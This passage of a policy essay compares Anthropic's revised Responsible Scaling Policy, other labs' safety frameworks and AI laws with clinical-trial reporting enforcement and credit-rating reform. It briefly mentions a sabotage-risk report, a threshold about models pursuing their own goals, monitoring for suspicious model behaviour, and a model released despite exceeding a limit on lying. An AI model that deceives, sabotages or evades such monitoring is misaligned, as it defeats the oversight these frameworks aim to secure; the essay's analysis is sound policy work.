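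The argument about incentives is plausible, but the record only partly supports it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 when the evidence was unclear, the opposite of what the argument would lead us to expect. However, Anthropic itself describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable. The incentive would matter more at safety levels where complying meant stopping.

### The critics' case and GovAI's verdict

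Many people had thought the pause commitment was binding. Some critics say Anthropic's employees repeatedly told them it was, and that people chose where to work partly because of it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression but questioned how many people had received specific promises. Williams and Freund also think the company failed to correct the impression. If so, the footnote is a poor defence, because Anthropic benefited from a reputation for firmer promises than it had made.

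Critics also object to how easily Anthropic can change the policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. If a company can withdraw a promise to pause on the day it would apply, the promise gives outsiders little more assurance than a statement of present intentions. A fixed delay between announcing a weaker rule and relying on it would give staff, customers and legislators time to object.

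Every lasting rule needs some way to change, and the thresholds and test methods in a framework written for the chat programs of 2023 were bound to need major repairs. Anthropic can make the same argument about the pause commitment, but it is less convincing there, since competition with less careful developers was already foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic also gave up the commitment before finding out the consequences of keeping it, as it acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless developers press on, "has not yet arisen".

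Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 and then became more positive. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the promise and stop, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger its models added. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other leading developer provided in a structured way.

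They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pause commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but Anthropic would attract less scrutiny by admitting a high risk in a report and defending the release. They suggested firmer promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

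Their overall verdict depends on their doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. If they were right, the public lost less than the old wording suggested. But even without a pause, the pledge could have influenced the company, for instance by making it start work on safeguards earlier. Anthropic says the old policy did this for ASL-3.

Version 3.0 only partly passes the test for a justified revision. The original policy was meant to limit the danger from Anthropic's own models and to encourage others to act. The Risk Reports may serve the second purpose better than thresholds that nobody could apply with confidence. For the first purpose, though, Anthropic replaced a barrier to training or releasing a dangerous model with a disclosure, which prevents neither. That change is erosion, even if Anthropic's account of the pressures behind it is correct.

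### The automated-research threshold in 2026

Later in 2026 Anthropic had to apply one of its rewritten thresholds. The old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a full argument that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

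Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, at which two years of AI progress happen in one year. The timing counts against the change, because Anthropic was close enough to the old threshold to have trouble saying whether it had crossed it. In the change's favour, the company had already begun, with the sabotage report, to provide much of what the old rule would have required.

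Anthropic then revised the definition of the higher threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and would now fall to 0.5 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 1. The threshold is not met, because progress is no faster than before, even though AI has doubled what the pace would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might continue without speeding up.

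In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than the threshold, a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the relevant section, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article written with help from a bot, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

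On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its sale of shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and had not observed a doubling in current models. Zinner found no notice on the company's news or policy pages. American securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors in such filings, so it may have given Anthropic a stronger reason to tell investors than the company's own policy gave it to tell the public.

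Both sides can claim some support from this. Anthropic declared a threshold crossed on uncertain evidence, as Karnofsky's argument predicts for a company that no longer faces an automatic pause. A critic can answer that Anthropic did so only after greatly reducing what a crossing would oblige it to do. The policy now mostly requires more work on safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic must keep central records of critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It must also complete major security projects, assess its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings for outside review.

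On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its behaviour, and might extend the delay if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

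The delay is evidence against the view that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, but it is weaker evidence about a long pause, which might set the company back far more than six weeks. The delay differs from the old promise in that Anthropic chose when to stop and will decide when it has done enough. Amodei still regards a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

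### Exceptions at other companies

Other developers had made their safeguards depend on their rivals before Anthropic removed its pledge.

| Framework | When the company may do less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government for regulation |
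| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model does not "uniquely" enable a catastrophe | Built into the definition of the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and remain more protective than the rival |
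| Anthropic, February 2026 | Stricter safeguards are recommendations, except in the two situations involving rivals | Explain any reliance on rivals' risks in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three from 2025. Because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering their standards by citing each other's cuts. Both could still cite a third developer with almost no safeguards to justify much lower standards. Google DeepMind wrote more loosely that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protections. It did not say how many others, or how outsiders would know that it had changed its approach.

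Meta's exception is easier to miss. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta was to stop developing a model whose risk was critical and withhold one whose risk was high. But the risk assessment considered whether the model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. If a rival's model already offered the same dangerous help, Meta's model might not count as high risk, and Meta could then release it without announcing an exception.

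The July 2026 AI Safety Index, whose publisher campaigns on AI risk, counts all four companies as having weakened or voided a pledge to pause. The changes are quite different, however. For example, OpenAI's exception still has conditions, whereas Anthropic deleted its general pledge.

The dates also complicate GovAI's worry that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had adopted their clauses about a year earlier. Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 came before both, so it could have influenced them, but the order of publication alone doesn't show that it did.

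### When the law requires a framework

A company that breaks a voluntary framework mainly risks its reputation. California, New York and the European Union have each added legal penalties, in different ways.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What the regulator can punish | Failing to publish or follow a framework, or making materially false statements about it | Similar breaches | Breaches of the AI Act, which companies can show they meet by following the Code |
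| Can the company amend its framework? | Yes, with a published justification within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must give the new text to the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In 2025, before California's SB 53 applied, xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying. If a large developer did the same now, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty. But the developer could avoid this penalty by raising its limit above the model's score before the release, then publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

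A law of this kind can also discourage companies from making ambitious promises, since a company can lower its risk of punishment by promising less. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting minimum standards, but SB 53 mostly lets developers set their own.

The best-known document is also not always the one the law enforces. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and says its Responsible Scaling Policy is not meant to cover all of them. The two documents can even define catastrophic risk differently. Removing a promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore does not necessarily change what California can enforce, and a breach of that policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

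The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about pausing than the American laws. Its signatories, including Anthropic, agree to proceed with a model only if the model's risks are acceptable under criteria in their own frameworks. This restores something close to the promise Anthropic dropped from its voluntary policy. Companies still write the criteria, but they must show the unredacted framework to the AI Office. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

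Enforcement has had little time to develop. The EU's power to fine these developers is four months old, and New York's law has not taken effect. In an early dispute in California, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI denied it, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Unless the office discloses more, outsiders cannot tell whether it has accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, is still examining it, or has never looked.

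California was considering stronger measures by November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A shutdown power would let the state stop a dangerous model even if the company had amended its framework to allow that model.

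## Drug-trial reporting: legal duties that were seldom enforced

The legal duty to report test results is much older in medicine than in AI. Since 2007, US law has required companies and researchers to submit the results of many medical trials to a public government website, and those who ignore a formal notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day. By July 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had listed no fines. Reporting has improved anyway, though slowly and from a very low level.

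### Missing trials and switched outcomes

A company may run several trials of a drug and publish only the ones that went well, which makes the drug look better than it is. Even when every trial is published, outcome switching can mislead doctors. A trial's plan names a primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked, such as a depression score after eight weeks. Researchers also collect many other measurements, and after seeing the data they may present a more favorable one as the main result.

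If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who stick to one outcome chosen in advance keep the chance at 5%.

The FDA's files make it possible to measure both problems. The agency receives trial plans before the trials start, and a company seeking approval for a drug must hand over the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. Erick Turner and colleagues compared those files with the medical journals for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008):

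| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 94% of those appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 to be positive. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Companies may have held back the negative trials, or journals may have rejected them, but the comparison cannot show which.

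Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The table above implies 8%, because the later paper apparently classifies one old trial differently.) Six negative trials were never published. The other two were published only in a combined analysis, which did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. Its result was significant, but would not have been if the two trials had been combined by the planned method.

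Reporting of negative trials differed greatly between drugs. Journals accurately reported all five negative trials of the two drugs approved in 2013, but none of the five negative trials of another drug, vilazodone, appeared. Turner and colleagues also list each trial's public registration number, if it had one. All six missing trials lack a number, while all eight negative trials with a number appeared in some form. This fits the idea that registration makes a trial harder to leave unpublished. But five of the six missing trials tested vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect that drug's history more than the effect of registration.

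### Four fixes between 1997 and 2017

| Fix | Main requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 law | Register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions | No penalty for failing to register |
| 2005 journal policy | Register a trial before enrolling patients, or lose the chance to publish in member journals | Depends on editors to apply it |
| 2007 law | Register more kinds of trial and submit results within a year | Unclear which trials it covers |
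| 2017 rule | Same duties, with precise criteria for who must report | Depends on the FDA to enforce it |

ClinicalTrials.gov, the register that Congress ordered in 1997, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, observed that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration. They also cited a $2.5 million lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004 over suppressed trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

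Medical journals had more success. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if it had been registered in advance. The policy took effect the next year, and registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues.

The editors controlled who could publish in leading journals. Losing that chance can hurt a researcher's career, so F in the earlier inequality was large. Registering a trial takes little work, so c was small. Editors could also raise p, the chance of catching a breach, by asking for a registration number with each paper. Some evidently did not insist, since Turner and colleagues report that many journals that claim to support the policy still publish a substantial number of trials registered late or never. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*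 covers 1,091 trials with main completion dates from 2014 to 2017, of which researchers had registered only 64% in advance.

In 2007 Congress required the release of results, which the journals' policy had not. The sponsor, the organization in charge of the trial, normally has a year from the last measurement of the primary outcome to comply. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the exceptions. Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, are exempt, as are small studies of whether a device is feasible. A sponsor still seeking approval for a product can delay for up to two more years, and any sponsor can request extra time for a good reason, such as a natural disaster.

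For the first decade, lawyers and researchers disagreed about which trials the 2007 law covered. The government settled most of the disagreement with a rule that took effect in 2017 and tied the criteria for coverage to specific fields in the register. Before then, outsiders could not reliably tell who was breaking the law, and officials had not begun to enforce it. One of the researchers who studied compliance in 2015 said enforcement was on hold pending the rule, according to Duke Health, her institution.

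A federal court widened the duty again in February 2020, when it ruled that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017 that the government had treated as exempt. Much medical research still falls outside the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in October 2020, but counted only four that American law required the universities to report, excluding the older trials affected by the ruling.

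### Whether registration changed what trials found

If researchers can no longer choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, fewer trials should look successful. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported such a drop in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They examined 55 large trials on heart disease and its risk factors, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered only the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.

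The drop is large, but comparing two periods cannot isolate the cause. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither changes in industry funding nor changes in the use of placebos explained the difference.

The antidepressant trials offer a rough comparison, because the FDA held the plans for trials of both the older and newer drugs. The FDA judged 51% of the older trials and 50% of the newer ones to be positive. So the success rate held steady in antidepressant trials, where the FDA had known the planned outcomes all along, but fell in heart disease trials, where registration was new. This would be expected if registration had reduced outcome switching, though depression and heart disease differ in too many ways for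 the comparison to settle the matter.

### Comparing papers with the register

ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a public, dated copy of every version of a trial's entry. If researchers register a depression score at eight weeks as their outcome and later change it to four weeks, both versions remain visible. A reader can therefore compare the outcome in a published paper with the one registered before the first patient joined. Readers of an AI company's system card seldom have such a baseline, so they usually cannot tell which tests the company planned, or whether it ran others and left them out.

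In the COMPare project, researchers at the University of Oxford checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). They compared the outcomes reported in each paper with those listed in the trial's protocol, its full written plan, or with those in its registry entry if no protocol from before the trial was public. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. The papers also added about five new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

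The researchers found discrepancies in 58 trials and wrote to the journals asking for corrections. Journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days:

- *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *BMJ* published every letter about their trials.
- *The Lancet* published most of them.
- *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none.

All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard under which authors should explain any change to their trial's outcomes. This looks like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which an organization adopts a rule without changing its daily work.

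Editors at *Annals* defended their practice, arguing that registry entries can be vague or out of date, so a mismatch does not prove that a paper is misleading. This is fair, and researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome before they see any data. The total of 58 also includes minor changes, such as a missing secondary outcome, alongside serious ones. But only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial, so for the rest, readers had nothing better than the register. And researchers with a good reason for a change could satisfy CONSORT by stating it.

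Journals could remove much of the temptation by deciding whether to accept a study before anyone knows its results. Turner and colleagues recommend this format, known as Registered Reports. By 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields offered it, but few major medical journals did.

### How many sponsors report their results

Three studies give figures for compliance with the 2007 law. Anderson and colleagues (2015) analysed trials that ended in the law's early years, as the medical news site MDedge reported. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first study to apply the 2017 rule's criteria to the whole register. The FDA published a figure from its own internal analysis in April 2026.

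| | Anderson and colleagues | DeVito and colleagues | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 13,327 that ended in 2008–2012 | 4,209 with results due by September 2019 | Number and period not disclosed |
| How they decided which trials the law covered | An algorithm from before the 2017 rule | The 2017 rule's criteria | "Highly likely" to be covered |
| Results within a year | 13.4% | 40.9% | Not given |
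| Results at any time | 38.3% | 63.8% | 70.4% |

The rise between the first two studies is partly an artefact. DeVito and colleagues point out that earlier researchers included trials the law did not cover, because the register then lacked the information needed to exclude them. But misclassification would have to be severe to explain the whole rise. Anderson and colleagues found about 1,790 trials with results on time. Those would make up 40.9% of the trials the law covered only if it covered about 4,370 of the 13,327 in the sample, meaning two-thirds had been wrongly included. Many of Anderson's trials had also had longer to report than DeVito's, yet a smaller share of Anderson's trials had reported. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real.

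The later rise from 63.8% to 70.4% is much weaker evidence. The earliest deadlines in DeVito's study fell in January 2018, so no trial was more than about 20 months past its deadline. The FDA's figure may include trials that are many years past theirs, and the share with results tends to grow as late results come in, even if sponsors' habits stay the same. The FDA also gave no on-time rate, so its release doesn't show whether sponsors have become more punctual.

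Another comparison, however, seems to show that reporting got worse. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) put the share of covered trials missing results at 23%, and the FDA put it at 29.6% two years later. The two analyses may not have covered the same kinds of trial, and the FDA has not explained its selection well enough to check.

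DeVito and colleagues provide the best evidence on short-term change because they applied the same definition every month. The share of trials reported on time stopped improving in July 2018 and stayed flat until their study ended in September 2019. Together, the long comparison and the monthly one suggest that reporting improved over about a decade but stalled soon after the new rule took hold. Neither finding fits simple erosion, since compliance never reached a high level to fall from.

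A trial with no results in the register may have appeared in a journal. At the California universities, 46% of trials had results in the register but 69% had a journal article. Looking only at the register therefore overstates how many trials went completely unreported. But journal articles are an imperfect substitute, because outcome switching happens in them, and DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that often found registry results more complete.

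### From reminder to fine

| Step | What the FDA does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Asks the sponsor or researcher to comply voluntarily | More than 2,200 recipients in March 2026 |
| Pre-notice | Describes a suspected breach and asks for a response within 30 days | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | Formally finds a violation and allows another 30 days to correct it | 8 from 2021 to April 2026 |
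| Fine | Charges up to $10,000 for the violations, then up to $10,000 for each further day | None listed by July 2026 |

The fines in the table are the original amounts in the statute, which the government raises each year for inflation. The counts of pre-notices and notices come from *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), and the source for the absence of fines is FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*. The FDA added the reminder, which is not a required step, in 2026 for more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not passed the register's quality checks.

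The FDA was slow to begin enforcement. It finalized its guidance on penalties in August 2020 and sent its first notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. It has also been slow with individual cases. Its list of notices and its *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance* together give the dates of both the pre-notice and the formal notice for seven of the eight recipients. Each had 30 days to respond to the pre-notice, but the formal notice came between about nine months and just over two years after it. The longest wait was for Mezzion Pharma, which received a pre-notice in December 2023 and a notice in January 2026.

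A year of the law's daily fines would total $3.65 million at the statutory rate, more than three times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. But a sponsor will probably pay nothing, even if it reports years late, as long as it submits its results soon after the FDA writes to it. The daily fine does not begin until 30 days after a formal notice, and the FDA takes corrections into account when it considers any penalty.

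The FDA also sends few letters. It sent 39 pre-notices in 2023, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Open Up Your Eyes* (2024). If each covered one trial, the agency would need about 77 years at that pace to send one for each of the 3,000 trials behind its 2026 reminders. In the inequality, pF is close to zero because p is tiny, so raising F would hardly change it.

Yet the few letters that the FDA sends seem to work. Curtin and colleagues, who work with the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), report that more than 90% of the 57 pre-notices in an earlier UAEM study led to compliance. The first company to receive a formal notice, Acceleron Pharma, had not answered its pre-notice for nine months. It filed the negative results of its trial within a day of the formal notice, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA chose whom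 to write to, so other sponsors might respond less readily. The agency could find out by sending many more letters, which cost little compared with a court case.

The FDA may be moving in that direction. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. If both were formal notices, the FDA has issued at least ten since 2021. It has not announced how many sponsors submitted results after the March reminders. That number would be the best test so far of whether a mass mailing works.

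### Concealment or disorganization

Marty Makary, announcing the reminders as FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise on FDA rules, think deliberate concealment is the exception. In their experience, sponsors more often miss deadlines, lose the staff who knew about the trial or never decide who should file the results. Some companies have closed, leaving nobody to file them.

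Duchesnay's case partly supports them. The company had tested a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents. In a March 2026 pre-notice, the FDA acknowledged that the company had entered results in the system in June 2022. But the company had not completed the submission, and the results were still missing nearly four years later.

Drug companies report trial results more often than universities and government bodies do, even though they have the strongest commercial reason to hide bad results. In Anderson's study, companies reported 17.0% of their trials within a year, compared with 8.1% for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health and 5.7% for those with other government or academic funding, according to The Hospitalist. In DeVito's study, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and government, after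 adjusting for other features of the trials. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%. Sponsors with many registered trials also did much better than those with few, probably because they have staff whose job is to file results.

Companies may also have more to lose. A company applying for drug approval often has to certify that it has complied with the reporting rules, and knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026) describes prosecution as highly unlikely, but notes that a company with missing results may be unable to sign the certification. This check works better than the daily fine in one respect, because the company comes to the FDA for approval and the agency does not have to seek it out. The check does not apply to university researchers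 with no product to sell.

None of this rules out concealment. DeVito and colleagues found that industry reporting rises steeply just before the deadline, but that an overdue company trial is more likely to stay unreported than an overdue trial from another sponsor. Some companies that miss the deadline may therefore never have meant to meet it. To measure concealment, researchers would need the results of the missing trials, as Turner's group obtained from the FDA's files. Those files became available for drugs the FDA approved, so trials of abandoned drugs would be much harder to check.

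### Public trackers

The FDA does not publicly track who complies, so the Bennett Institute at Oxford does. Its *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* uses the register to list each overdue trial, its sponsor and the number of days it is late, and ranks sponsors. The institute had updated its data as recently as November 2026.

Two legal changes make the tracker possible. The 2017 rule set criteria precise enough for a computer to apply to the register. The law also makes sponsors responsible for keeping their entries accurate, so a sponsor that appears late because of its own careless entry is in breach anyway. Sponsors enter the information themselves, unlike in industries where equipment records events automatically.

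The tracker also estimates how much the government could have collected in fines, a total that had passed $5 billion by the time of the 2022 antidepressant study. Sponsors that never received a formal notice do not owe this money, because the daily fine starts only after a notice. The total is better read as an estimate of what the FDA gave up by not sending notices.

Some evidence suggests that publicity leads sponsors to report. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign that used the tracker's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some improved notably, while others stayed the same or got worse. The campaign had no comparison group, and sponsors chosen for poor records might have improved a little anyway. The gain is also much smaller than the response to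 the FDA's pre-notices, though the recipients of those could see that they might be fined.

Goldacre had called for this kind of public audit, and for holding individuals accountable, in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015). He later co-wrote DeVito's study and led COMPare, and the tracker belongs to AllTrials, a campaign for full reporting. Much of the evidence on compliance therefore comes from people who want stricter enforcement, but their data and code are public, so a sponsor that disputes a result can check it.

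The tracker relies on outside funding and could lapse without it. But the law would still require sponsors to update the register, and another group could restart the tracker from the published code. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has no such register to draw on, so it depends much more on companies' cooperation.

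## Credit ratings: reform while the rated party still pays

The seller of a bond usually chooses the agency that rates it and pays that agency's fee, whereas a drug company cannot choose which regulator reviews its trials. Congress has passed two major reforms of credit rating since 2006, but bond sellers still usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

### How ratings work and who pays for them

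A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full. S&P and Fitch use a scale from AAA, the safest grade, down to D for default, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and those below are speculative grade, or junk. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue about 95% of outstanding ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024).

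John Moody founded the first rating agency in 1909, and for decades investors paid for ratings. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* explains that photocopiers undermined this business in the 1970s, because one subscriber could copy a rating for everyone else. The agencies began charging bond issuers instead and made the ratings public. In 1975 the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), began using certain agencies' ratings in its rules on how much capital securities firms must hold. A good rating then became more valuable to issuers, because some investors could hold less capital against a highly rated bond.

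An agency that grades strictly under this system may lose the client. The danger is greatest in structured finance, where a bank pools thousands of mortgages or other loans and sells bonds that pay out as the borrowers repay. A few banks sold almost all of these bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, so losing one bank's business hurt an agency badly. Ordinary corporate bonds come from many companies, few of which matter much to an agency's income. By early 2007, structured finance brought in 53% of Moody's revenue. The agencies later cut many of their AAA ratings on structured finance bonds to junk.

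Ratings shopping, in which an issuer looks for the most generous agency, can inflate grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate a bond's grade with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, and the issuer hires only the one with the highest estimate. The published rating will be too high by about 0.85σ on average, for the same reason that a developer gains by publishing the best of several Chatbot Arena scores. Shopping would add about 0.17 notches to the rating of a simple corporate bond if σ were 0.2 notches, and about 1.3 notches to that of a complicated mortgage bond if σ were 1.5. It therefore inflates ratings most for bonds whose risk is hard to judge, which are the ones where investors most need the rating.

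### Two tests of the conflict of interest

S&P began charging issuers in 1974, after Moody's had done so. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After the switch, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

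Comparing ratings of the same bond largely rules out the explanation that companies had become safer. It doesn't show which level was right, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. But if the ratings depended only on the bonds, a change in who paid should not have affected them.

More competition between rating agencies does not necessarily improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's growth between 1995 and 2006, comparing industries where it won more business with those where it won less. Where Fitch grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. They argue that a reputation for accuracy earns an agency future fees, so an agency that expects to share those fees with a rival has less reason to protect its reputation.

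Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share in an industry was unrelated to the industry's profits, its growth in borrowing or the difficulty of predicting its defaults. They were checking whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse anyway. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after 2006 Moody's and S&P still gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch was strong. Fitch's share in 2006 ranged from 28% in consumer durables to 50% in utilities.

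### The 2006 act

Before 2006, the SEC recognized certain agencies' ratings for use in its rules without defining what qualified an agency. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act created a registration process, let the SEC examine registered agencies, and required them to disclose their past performance, procedures and conflicts of interest. Congress hoped openness and competition would improve ratings. The Act also barred the SEC from regulating agencies' rating methods, as the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies* explains.

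The act came too late to prevent the crisis. Annual sales of private mortgage-backed bonds had already grown from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006. The act also did little to increase competition. Ten agencies had registered by March 2024, but the largest three still earned 91% of the industry's revenue. If Becker and Milbourn are right, more competition for issuers' fees could have made ratings worse, so this part of the reform may have been flawed from the start.

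### What became of the Dodd-Frank provisions

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 went much further. In *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*, Manns argues that Congress combined several incompatible ideas by trying to make ratings less important, expose agencies to lawsuits and regulate them more closely. The table shows how the main provisions fared.

| Provision | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
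| Oversight (section 932) | An SEC office for ratings, yearly examinations, internal controls, and separation of rating from sales | The SEC opened the office in 2012 and still finds failures in its examinations |
| Suspension (932) | Power to suspend an agency for one class of bonds if its ratings are inaccurate | In force since 2010, but with no agreed standard of accuracy |
| Disclosure (932 and 938) | Published methods and track records, and consistent rating symbols | The SEC proposed rules in 2011 and had finalized them by 2016 |
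| Fraud lawsuits (933) | A lower hurdle for investors who sue | In force since 2010, but narrow |
| Inside information (939B) | An end to agencies' special access to companies' private information | Agencies obtained the same access through confidentiality agreements |
| Expert liability (939G) | Repeal of an exemption from lawsuits | Agencies refused to cooperate, and SEC staff waived a disclosure rule |
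| Assignment of agencies (939F) | A study, then a system to stop issuers choosing the agency for structured bonds | The SEC published the study in 2012 but created no system |
| Federal rules (939A) | Removal of ratings from federal regulations | The SEC finished its own rules in 2023 |

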